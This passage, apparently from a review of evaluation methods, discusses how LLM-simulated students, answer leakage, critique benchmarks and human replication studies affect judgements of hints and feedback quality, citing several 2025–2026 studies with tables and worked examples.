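However, simulated students also show knowledge they shouldn't have when the prompt spells out the misconception. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use to practise questioning. One pupil, Raphael, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. His profile states this rule, and says that he doesn't understand borrowing and will return to his own method on each new problem. But when a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, the model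 gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's rule produces.

Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations in which human annotators had marked 488 of 3,339 pupil utterances (about 15%) as violating the profile. The researchers had picked only conversations with at least one violation, so the usual rate must be lower. In the subtraction task, 66.9% of the violations involved knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had. A further 12.4% involved noticing or learning from a mistake when the profile ruled that out.

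The researchers then returned to earlier lapses and asked five model configurations the same teacher question, three times each. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, the model that produced the original lapses, violated the profile again.

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or minimal context | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, pasted into the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
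| The earlier conversation, replayed as turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

A simulated student that passes a single-question check may therefore fail in conversation. The replayed conversations may overstate this risk, because some probably contained earlier lapses that the model could continue.

More capable models generally lapsed less often in this study, but in Do and colleagues' test they ignored the content of the feedback most. A likely reason is that strong models are better at following an explicit profile, but also better at solving a problem when the prompt leaves out the misconception. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 lapsed slightly less on single questions with high reasoning effort than with none, but more in conversations.

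So stating the misconception in the prompt is worthwhile, but a tester still has to check whether the model keeps to it. Xu and colleagues also forbade learning in their student profiles, so their study measured only resistance to correction. A simulated student that never changed its answer would get a perfect score in that study but would be useless for testing hints.

### Whether real students would score much higher

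Do and colleagues didn't give the three kinds of feedback to real students, so there are no human scores for comparison. Their ideal student corrects the answer only when the feedback addresses the misconception, but real students often correct an answer after hearing only that it is wrong. Some errors are slips that a second look is enough to fix. On a four-option question, a student who learns that one option is wrong also has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one.

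A made-up example shows how far this could lower the score. Suppose 30% of errors are slips that students fix under any feedback, and that targeted feedback fixes 60% of the other errors while the controls fix none. The flip rate is then 0.72 for targeted feedback and 0.30 for each control. The score is 0.42, well below 1, even though the class could be responding to feedback exactly as a teacher would hope.

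Rates like Qwen3-4B's are much harder to explain this way. If 92% of students corrected their answers after "that's not the right answer", hardly anyone would need a hint. Slips are also an unlikely explanation because the Malrule answers come from faulty rules. The near-zero scores are good evidence that these models aren't behaving like students with misconceptions, but a tester can't use them to decide what score to aim for. Setting that target would take an experiment that randomly assigns the three kinds of feedback to students with the same errors.

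### Training a model to respond selectively

Do and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to change their answers only under targeted feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote example replies. Under targeted feedback, the simulated student corrected the answer. Under the other two kinds, it defended the answer, kept it without comment or expressed confusion. GPT-4o-mini also checked the examples, and the researchers discarded those that broke the rule. Training on the rest raised the Selective Flip Score by these amounts over the prompted models:

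| Model | Gain on Malrule | Gain on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.555 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.090 |

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A flip earned +1 under targeted feedback and −0.5 under the other two kinds, and failing to flip earned −1 and +0.5 respectively. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

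[(2*F*_T − 1) + (0.5 − *F*_M) + (0.5 − *F*_G)]/3 = (2/3) × SFS,

so maximising the reward maximises the score. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, this increased targeted flips without increasing misaligned ones. The exception was Llama on Eedi, where both rose. Training on pairs of better and worse replies brought smaller and less consistent improvements. Models trained on one dataset also improved substantially on the other, so they hadn't just memorised particular problems.

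This shows that a small model can learn to distinguish relevant from irrelevant feedback. But the researchers decided how a student should respond, and another model wrote the examples. The training used no real students' reactions to feedback, so a high score afterwards shows that the model follows the researchers' rule, which real students may not follow. Some students accept bad advice, and others stick to a wrong answer after an excellent explanation.

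Another approach is to remove knowledge from the model, so that it has less knowledge to suppress. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to forget the answers to selected questions. As they forgot more, their answers became less accurate and their explanations less clear. They recovered some of the knowledge when a second model coached them with corrections and explanations. A tester would still need to check that irrelevant coaching doesn't produce the same recovery.

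### Simulators trained on students' records

If developers train a simulated student on real students' behaviour, they don't have to invent a rule for how students respond. Scarlatos and colleagues had models read real maths tutoring dialogues up to a tutor's message and predict the student's next turn. The test set had 382 dialogues between trained tutors and middle-school students on the Eedi platform. The table compares the results of GPT-4.1 given only a short instruction, the best result from any model trained on the dialogues, and the results of GPT-4.1 given a summary of how the student behaved in that same dialogue.

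| Match with the recorded turn | GPT-4.1, short prompt | Best trained model | GPT-4.1, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of turn, such as answering or asking | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Right or wrong when the student was | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 2% | 8% | 19% |

Prompted models matched the correctness of students' answers about as well as trained models did, because both the prompted models and the students mostly answered correctly. But the prompted models rarely reproduced a student's actual mistake. Even with the summary, GPT-4.1 did so less than a fifth of the time. Three people with experience teaching or tutoring maths checked a sample of 190 turns and found similarly low rates of matching mistakes. A perfect match isn't possible, since the same student might answer differently on another day, and nobody knows how high a good simulator could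 score.

The low error match matters less if the test starts from a real student's wrong answer, because the simulated student doesn't have to invent the mistake. It is a bigger problem in a conversation, where the simulated student has to produce the next mistake and that mistake determines what the next hint should address.

Simulated programming students also tend to solve exercises too early. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* tested how well simulators predicted up to five submissions ahead, using 1,000 sequences of submissions from 384 students. Prompted models often submitted a fully correct program while the real student was still working, so they missed many of the student's remaining steps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini covered only 34% of the steps, fewer than much smaller models that were also only prompted. Trained models did better, but the only feedback they received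 was test results and error messages. The researchers had also removed attempts that never passed a test, and about 98% of the remaining test sequences ended in success. The simulators therefore learned little about students who give up, who may need hints most.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on pooled records from many learners, then trained each simulator further on one person's records. They measured each simulator's fidelity (how well it matched that person's responses) and responsiveness (how often it responded correctly after guidance).

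| Domain | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (30 players) | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing (15 learners) | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths (15 students) | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

In chess, the simulators predicted a player's exact move about half the time. GPT-5.4 did so less than half as often, and Maia2, a model built to predict human moves from a player's rating, did so 45.4% of the time.

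The maths result is much weaker than it looks. The simulator chose between the student's own answer and up to three answers that other students often gave. In 70.6% of the test records, the student's own answer was correct. A program that always chose the correct answer, without imitating any student, would therefore have a fidelity of 0.706, higher than StudentSim's 0.638.

Responsiveness has a more serious problem for anyone testing hints, because it doesn't show whether the simulator responds to what a hint says. Yang and colleagues compared the simulator's response after guidance with the correct response, because they had no record of what most of the real students did next. The measure corresponds to *F*_T alone, with no misaligned or generic control. In Do and colleagues' experiment, untrained Qwen3-4B flipped 94% of the time under targeted feedback, which counted against it because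 it flipped almost as often in the other conditions.

The training data also encouraged compliance, because the response after the guidance was correct in every guided example. In chess, responsiveness was 0.17 when training included no guided examples and 0.83 when they made up 2.5% of the mix. Yang and colleagues argue that the measure suits their purpose of rewarding a tutor for moving a student towards the right answer. They leave the comparison with students' actual responses to future studies, so for now a high score shows only that the simulator can use guidance.

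### Closer imitation has not been shown to give better judgements

None of these studies shows that a simulator that imitates students more closely is better at predicting which feedback will help them. The most direct evidence is mixed, and it concerns ratings of feedback rather than success on a task. Furuhashi and colleagues added real students' personality traits to the prompt and measured how well six models reproduced the students' average ratings. The predicted scores moved closer to the real ones for all six models. But a developer choosing between two kinds of hint needs the ranking to be right, and the models' rankings of the kinds of feedback improved for only three. Gemini 3.5 Flash's correlation with the students' ranking rose from 0.43 to 0.71, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

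Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, simulated students who try to get through exercises without learning and students who keep trying without making progress. The gap between simulated and real rates of correct answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for the first group and from 0.51 to 0.18 for the second. Despite this large improvement in realism, the automated evaluation of tutors still didn't fully agree with human judgement.

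Yang and colleagues come closest to a practical test. They trained a chess tutor by rewarding it when a simulated student's move improved, using either StudentSim or GPT-5.4 as the student. Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' advice. With StudentSim, 90.5% of the responses had no seriously misleading error, compared with 71.6% with GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for a tutor without this training. But only the StudentSim reward included penalties for misdescribing the board and straying from the preferred teaching style. The players rated accuracy and fit to a particular student's preferred style, among other things, so the penalties alone could explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues also trained the tutor with the pooled simulator, so the experiment didn't test the benefit of imitating individuals.

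A fair comparison would use two simulators, one closer to real students than the other, to evaluate the same hints, and then check which set of evaluations better predicted real students' success. Do and colleagues didn't test whether simulators with higher Selective Flip Scores give more accurate evaluations of hints. The score is still useful for ruling simulators out, since one that succeeds equally often with good and irrelevant hints can't be used to tell them apart.

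### Adding the controls to a test

The contrastive test is easy to add to the paired comparison:

1. Collect real wrong answers or faulty programs and have a teacher identify the cause of each. State the misconception in the simulated student's prompt.

2. Prepare three texts for each error: the hint under test, a hint about a different error in the same exercise, and a fixed sentence saying that the answer is wrong. In a programming course, hints for classmates' programs are a cheap source of irrelevant ones, though someone must check that they don't happen to apply. Keep the two hints similar in length, and exclude any that give the answer.

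3. Keep the rest of the prompt the same and run each text equally often, alongside the usual baseline.

4. If the hints will be part of a conversation, repeat the test with several earlier turns in the prompt.

5. Report all three success rates, because the Selective Flip Score alone can hide a response to detail.

| Result | Likely explanation | What the simulated student can be used for |
|---|---|---|
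| The relevant hint clearly beats both controls | The model uses the content of the hint | Comparing hints, subject to a check with real students |
| Both hints beat the generic sentence by about the same amount | The model responds to any detailed feedback | Not for telling relevant hints from irrelevant ones |
| All three texts do about equally well | The model solves the exercise by itself | Not for judging hints |

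In the last two cases, the tester can switch to harder exercises, a weaker model, or a model trained to respond selectively, and then rerun the controls. A simulated student that improves equally under all three kinds of feedback shouldn't be trusted to judge hints, however often it succeeds.

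## Telling useful feedback from a leaked answer

A pupil solving 3*x* + 6 = 177 divides 177 by 3 to get 59, subtracts 6 and answers 53. A good hint might be a question about which operation to undo first, the multiplication or the addition. A bad one might just be "The answer is 57." A simulated student can copy 57 and be right every time, so the bad hint gets a perfect score for downstream success. It would also pass Phung and colleagues' acceptance rule, with ten successes out of ten.

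The relevance controls in Do and colleagues' test don't detect leaked answers. The hint "The answer is 57" applies only to one exercise, so a simulated student can succeed with it, fail with an irrelevant hint, and get a high Selective Flip Score. Do and colleagues avoided the problem by telling the model that wrote their feedback not to reveal answers. A tester who judges someone else's hints can't do that and has to measure answer leakage separately.

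### How leaks can reverse a ranking

In a made-up example, two hint writers each write hints for the same 100 problems. The simulated student has a 30% chance of solving any given problem without help and always solves it when the hint contains the answer.

| | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with any hint | 70 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Solved with a leaking hint | 50 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
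| Solved with a hint that doesn't leak | 20 of 50 (40%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gain over the baseline without leaks | 10 points | 30 points |

Writer A scores higher than Writer B on total success only because half of A's hints give the answer away. When A writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, it helps a third as much as B's.

Separating the leaks this way leaves each writer with a different set of problems. If A tends to leak on hard problems, its remaining 50 are easier than B's remaining 90, so the comparison makes A look better than it is. It is safer to compare the writers only on problems where neither leaked, and to measure the baseline on those same problems.

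This also happens with real hint writers. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, had 18 open-weight models each write four hints for 1,000 science questions. A different model, Gemma-2-9B, then answered the questions with and without the hints. The gain from the hints is

gain = *R*(with hints) − *R*(without hints),

where *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's response. The table shows four of the 18 writers.

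| Hint writer | Gain from all four hints | Exact answer appears in the hints | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.513 | 57% | 0.412 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.473 | 18% | 0.519 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.429 | 2% | 0.568 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.354 | 1% | 0.534 |

The smallest of the 18 models, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest gain and also leaked the most. Across the models, gain and leakage had a correlation above 0.7. The combined score, which averages the gain with measures of factual consistency, variety and the absence of the exact answer, ranks Mistral-Small first and Qwen3-0.6B second from last. But the equal weights are arbitrary, and a high gain produced by leaks can offset the lower score for leaking. Reporting success and leakage side by side avoids this.

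### What explanation research did about leaks

Researchers met the same problem earlier when they scored explanations by simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's output after reading its explanation. One model answered "exhaustion" when asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It explained that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A reader can predict the output from that sentence without learning how the model chose it.

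Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a small language model, T5-Base, as the reader. It predicted each output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. They counted an explanation as leaking if the reader could predict the output from the explanation alone. Let *a* be 1 if the prediction from both texts is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the same for the prediction from the input alone. Then

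LAS₀ = average of (*a* − *b*) over the explanations that don't leak,

LAS₁ = average of (*a* − *b*) over the explanations that leak,

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁)/2.

For writer A in the made-up example, LAS₀ is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 and LAS₁ is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, so LAS is 0.40. Writer B has 0.30 and 0.70, so its LAS is 0.50 and it now ranks first. Because the two parts are weighted equally, A gains nothing by leaking more often. However, B's ten leaking hints count as much as its other ninety, so a few unusual cases can change the score a lot. LAS₀ is more useful for hints.

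Hase and colleagues didn't treat leakage as a fault in itself. They estimated that people's explanations leak the answer in about 85% of cases on one dataset and 97% on another, because someone who explains a choice usually names it. A teacher, by contrast, often has a reason to hold the answer back. Hase and colleagues' leak test will also count some uninformative explanations as leaks on multiple-choice questions, because a reader who guesses among three options will be right a third of the time.

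Another solution is to have the reader predict a different output from the one explained. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers generated follow-up questions for each explanation and kept those to which it implied an answer. They then calculated two scores:

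simulation precision = share of the kept questions on which the model answers as the reader expected,

simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of kept questions.

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's simulation precision is 5/6, or 83%. Its generality is higher when it covers a wider variety of questions.

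For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was only about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because few people in Morocco eat pork, then said that pork belly would not be hard to find. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise. The test could detect bad explanations, though, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected.

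Chen and colleagues also checked whether a model could replace the human reader. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.486 versus 0.504). But the people had passed a qualification exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, so the result is weaker evidence about how an ordinary reader would understand an explanation.

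### Reading an explanation and learning from it

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares types of explanation in two ways. In the first, GPT-5-mini predicted how a smaller model would answer a second question about a Wikipedia passage, with and without an explanation of the smaller model's first answer. In the second, the researchers trained another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate the smaller model's answers, either with or without its explanations, then tested it on new questions without explanations. The table shows how much explanations raised the exact-match rate, in percentage points, for two of the three models whose answers were explained.

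| Type of explanation | Llama: in the prompt | Llama: in training | Mistral: in the prompt | Mistral: in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Quotation of the most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Fluent rewriting of the influential evidence | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

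Quoted sentences ranked second when GPT-5-mini could read them in the prompt, but they didn't help in training. Justifications written after the answer helped little in the prompt but gave Mistral its largest training gain. That gain was larger than the one from reasoning by only about 12 questions out of 1,204, so the order of those two could be chance. The difference between how quoted sentences did in the prompt and in training is much clearer.

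A likely reason is that the quotations leaked part of the task. In the published prompts, GPT-5-mini gets both questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may contain the answer to the second question. Even randomly chosen sentences raised its score for Llama by 4.5 points. The trained model did get the passage when answering, so the quotations gave it less new information. The gain from quoted sentences also depended on the reader, falling from 16.9 to 3.9 points for Llama when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini.

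The reasoning also leaked answers. For example, one second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office. To test how much of the benefit was specific to the model being explained, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini a different model's reasoning. In every pairing, this produced at least 79% of the gain from the explained model's own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that any competent model could have supplied.

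Asking about a new case stops a reader from copying the old answer, but the explanation can still contain the answer to the new case. For hints, the new exercise should need the same method but different facts. All the readers in this comparison were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with both people and models.

### Critiques judged by the revision that follows

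A critique of a finished solution can be tested the same way, by checking whether it leads to a better solution. CriticBench, an earlier benchmark, checked only whether the critique correctly called the solution right or wrong. For *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), graduate students reviewed critiques scored this way and found that 30% were poor, for example because they misidentified the error. But 86% of the poor critiques had correctly judged whether the solution was right.

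*RealCritic* uses a closed loop, scoring each critique by the correction it leads to. A model receives a problem and another model's solution, criticises the solution step by step, and writes a corrected version. The score is the share of corrected versions with the right final answer. The benchmark has 2,093 problems from eight sets of maths and science questions. About half of the supplied solutions are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%.

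| Model | Solves the problem directly | After criticising its own solution | After criticising another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

All six models scored above 50% when they criticised another model's solution, but this doesn't establish that their critiques work. The same model writes the critique and the correction, so it can solve the problem from scratch and then write a critique that fits its own answer. A model that did this every time would match its score in the first column, and four of the six would have scored higher that way than they did by criticising.

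Results on individual problem sets suggest that the models did some of both. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they scored 35 to 44 points above the 50% mark, but they could already solve 89% to 97% of those problems directly. On olympiad problems, Llama solved 31.1% directly and 40.8% when given another model's solution to work from, so it must have used the solution. That doesn't show that its critiques were good, because half of the supplied solutions were already right.

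Tang and colleagues recognised this shortcut and wrote a check that used a model to look for responses that solved the problem before criticising the solution, or that noticed an error and then avoided it instead of fixing it. In a human review of 100 responses, 98 followed the required form, so the researchers didn't make the check compulsory. However, a response can follow that form even if the model worked out the answer first. This is a particular problem with o1-mini, which reasons at length before it writes the visible response. The critic is also instructed to explain how to correct each error it finds, which makes leaks more likely.

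### Giving the critique to a separate reviser

A cleaner design gives critiques from different sources to the same reviser. Problems the reviser would have solved anyway then raise every source's score equally, and a run without a critique measures by how much. The critic may still solve the problem itself, but what it finds can help the reviser only through the text of the critique, where a tester can check for a leaked answer.

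Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, ran a test of this kind on maths and programming tasks. Two models revised faulty work using feedback from three sources, with these shares of correct revisions:

| Source of the feedback | Revised by InternLM2-20B | Revised by Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4, corrected by human experts | 50.5% | 42.3% |

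Both revisers did best with the expert-corrected feedback and worst with Llama's, so the ranking of the sources didn't depend on which model did the revising. In a separate comparison, averaged over the models tested, 14.4% of revisions were correct without any feedback, 13.0% with the model's own feedback and 43.7% with the expert-corrected feedback. Without the no-feedback baseline, the model's own feedback might have seemed to help a little.

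The large advantage of the expert-corrected feedback is harder to interpret. For the maths and programming tasks, GPT-4 was given the correct answers when it drafted the feedback. Some of the feedback may therefore contain the answer, and the revisers may have succeeded by copying it. Lan and colleagues would have needed to check the feedback for leaked answers to distinguish this from better diagnosis of the errors.

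### When the user is itself a model

When one model reviews a program and the model that wrote it makes the changes before anyone sees the result, successful revision is the goal rather than a proxy for human benefit. The reviser doesn't need to learn anything, so the critique can include the corrected line. The reviser also doesn't need to respond as a beginner would.

A simulated student should be weak enough to need help, but the reviser in a test of critiques should be the model that will actually do the work, because a weaker one would make the critiques look more useful than they are. The critic should have only the information it will have in actual use, which usually excludes a reference solution.

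A measure of revision success has to count the correct answers that critiques turn wrong. On two sets of specialist science questions in *RealCritic*, critiques of other models' solutions lost 15 to 30 points this way. A developer should also compare critique and revision with having the critic do the task alone, since most of the models Tang and colleagues tested did better when they solved the problems directly.

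The earlier difficulties apply again when a person reads the critique to decide whether to trust the revision, because a critique can lead a model to the right fix and still give that person a false idea of what was wrong.

### Controls for leakage

Several controls are available for feedback that people will read. None of them is enough on its own.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
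|---|---|---|
| Give the bare answer instead of the feedback | That copying the answer is enough to succeed | Leaks of the working |
| Give the feedback without the task | That the text gives the answer by itself | Leaks that make sense only beside the task |
| Mask the answer in the feedback | Word-for-word copying | Paraphrases and worked steps |
| Add a rubric item for concealment | Leaks that the judge recognises | Leaks that the judge overlooks |
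| Test on a fresh problem of the same kind | Help that works only for the original answer | A complete recipe |
| Release hints one at a time | That only the last, most explicit hint worked | A leak in the first hint |

The bare-answer run shows how vulnerable the task is to a leaked answer. For 3*x* + 6 = 177, the simulated student needs only the number 57, so success on that problem alone can't show whether a hint was good. In the palindrome exercise, telling the student that the correct output for "hq" is 0 doesn't repair the program. The bare answer there is the corrected line of code.

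The hint "Subtract 6 from 177, then divide by 3" never mentions 57, so masking has no effect. But a simulated student that sees only the hint, and not the equation, can still calculate 57. This test adapts Hase and colleagues' method of predicting from the explanation alone. A rubric item such as Phung and colleagues' requirement that a hint leave some reasoning to the student should also catch the leak. Masking can also spoil a good hint if the answer is a number already in the problem.

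For the fresh-problem test, the tester puts the first problem and its hint in the prompt and asks the simulated student to solve 4*x* + 8 = 100. The student's faulty method gives 17 and the correct answer is 23, so copying 57 no longer works. The right comparison is a run with the first problem and only its answer, because a solved problem is useful by itself. If the student does no better with the hint than with the answer, the hint taught nothing more about the method.

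The hint "Subtract 6 from 177, then divide by 3" might do well on the fresh problem, since a capable model can adapt the steps. This is not necessarily a flaw, because worked examples are a normal way to teach. Passing the test shows that the hint is useful beyond one exercise, and the rubric is used to check whether it left the student anything to do. But if a model succeeds with the hint still in its prompt, that isn't evidence that a student would remember the method next week.

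A tester can release hints one at a time and measure the success rate after each. If success stays at 30% for three hints and jumps to 100% with the fourth, the fourth probably gave the answer away. Hints that raise success to 45%, 60% and 75% before the last one are more useful, although both sets end at 100%. The tester also needs a run with the same number of extra attempts but no hints, for comparison.

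### Chains of hints with human readers

Jangra and Muresan tested hints from Mistral-Small, the model with the best combined score, on 41 people. Each person answered 30 open science questions: ten without hints, ten with hints written in advance, and ten with hints adapted to their earlier attempts. Participants could ask for up to four hints per question, and afterwards said whether each hint had taught them something or given away the answer.

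On average, participants answered 6.4 out of ten questions correctly without hints, 7.6 with prepared hints and 7.9 with adapted ones. The section without hints always came first, so practice may account for part of the difference. Most participants had a university degree, so the results are weak evidence about schoolchildren.

The model's gain from a hint didn't predict whether people reported learning something from it. The correlation was −0.12 for the average gain from single hints and −0.14 for the gain from the whole chain. Jangra and Muresan didn't report whether the gain predicted which questions participants got right, which would be a fairer test because the gain is itself based on success.

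Automatic leak detectors also did badly. Participants said 15% of the prepared hints and 18% of the adapted ones gave away the answer. A search for the exact answer found only 7.5% of those leaks, though participants considered 83% of the hints it flagged to be leaks. Gemma3-27B, asked to judge whether the hints revealed too much, found 18% of the leaks, and only 27% of the hints it flagged were leaks. One question asked which atom the Bohr model works for, and a hint said it was the first element in the periodic table. Participants considered that a leak, but the text search missed it because the hint didn't contain the word "hydrogen".

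Whether that hint leaks the answer depends on what the reader knows. Jangra and Muresan's definition of a chain of hints requires that no hint make the user certain to succeed. This hint makes success certain for someone who knows the periodic table, but it may not help someone who doesn't. A leak rate from a simulated student therefore applies only to readers who know about as much as the model.

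After a wrong attempt, 31% of adapted hints led straight to a correct answer, compared with 24% of prepared hints. But adapted hints also leaked the answer slightly more often. The model wrote them one at a time without knowing how many would follow, so it couldn't plan how much to reveal in each. Their advantage may come partly from addressing the person's mistake and partly from revealing more, and it is difficult to separate the two.

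A second study had a much larger effect and a weaker control. In *HINTEVAL*, Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues (2025) gave 500 general-knowledge questions to 30 people, who answered 89 correctly without help. They then saw hints in sequence for the questions they had missed and answered another 312 correctly, which raised accuracy from 17.8% to 80.2%.

The researchers had tried to remove leaks beforehand by discarding hints with a leakage score above 0.8. These scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings of leakage (0.53), so they contained many errors. For a question whose answer was Michael Jackson, the hint "He is called the 'King of Pop'" scored 0.37. A hint that the musician holds 39 Guinness World Records scored 0.53, although it points to him much less clearly. Mozafari and colleagues also found that hints which narrowed down the possible answers tended to have higher leakage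 scores, so a strict filter would remove useful hints along with the leaks.

The study reports accuracy only before and after the full sequence of hints, so it can't show whether people succeeded after the first, subtle hint or the last, obvious one. It also had no group that retried the missed questions without hints.

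## Repeating the test with people in place of the simulated user

The most direct way to check a simulated test is to run it again with people in place of the simulated user. The assistant, tasks and scoring stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the change of user. Jangra and Muresan's study of hint chains didn't use the same scoring for both, since it compared the model's gain in success with people's reports of having learned something.

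Three studies from 2026 repeat the test with people in place of the simulated user, one on medical advice and two on customer service. None tests hints for students, but in all three someone has to complete a task with a model's help. A simulation may get the overall success rate right but be wrong about which tasks people fail, and it can also get the rate wrong but still pick the better of two assistants.

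### Where medical advice gets lost

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

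Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the scenarios and questions directly, and later repeated the study with simulated patients.

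| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which puts the control group's rate at 48% at most. The groups didn't differ reliably on the course of action. Without the control group, it would have been easy to conclude that the models helped people, but less than they could have.

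In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. So about 26 of the 60 points between the models' 94.9% and the participants' 34.5% were lost before the participant had a relevant condition to accept or reject.

Missing symptoms seem to be a large part of this. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

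Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints the replies. GPT-4o advised one participant to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller. It told the other, who had written "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", to go to the emergency room. The scenario described bleeding around the brain, so the second reply was correct.

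An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when at most about half of the participants went on to name one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have made them right about 34% of the time, so they could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that people use such tools mainly to gather and analyse information, and make the final decision themselves.

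The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between people and models. A list counted as correct if it had at least one match, so longer lists had an advantage, and the participants' lists were short. On the question about the course of action, which allowed only one answer, the models alone led by a much smaller margin, 56.3% to about 44%, and for Llama 3 the difference could have been due to chance.

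Missing information is likely to be less of a problem in tests of programming hints, because the hint writer sees the faulty program itself rather than the student's description of it. The student still has to recognise what is useful in the hint and act on it.

### The same study with simulated patients

For the replication, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play all the patients. In the prompt, they described a patient with no medical knowledge who had to assess their symptoms with the help of an AI model, and they told GPT-4o to use lay language, keep its messages short and not make up symptoms. GPT-4o discussed each scenario ten times with each of the three models, 300 conversations in total, and then answered the same two questions as the participants.

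The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models did alone. The simulation was more informative about identifying conditions, where accuracy fell from 94.9% for the models alone to 34.5% for people using them. Simulated patients scored 60.7%, reproducing a little over half of that drop. A developer with only the simulated results would have known that accuracy falls in conversation, but would have greatly underestimated how much.

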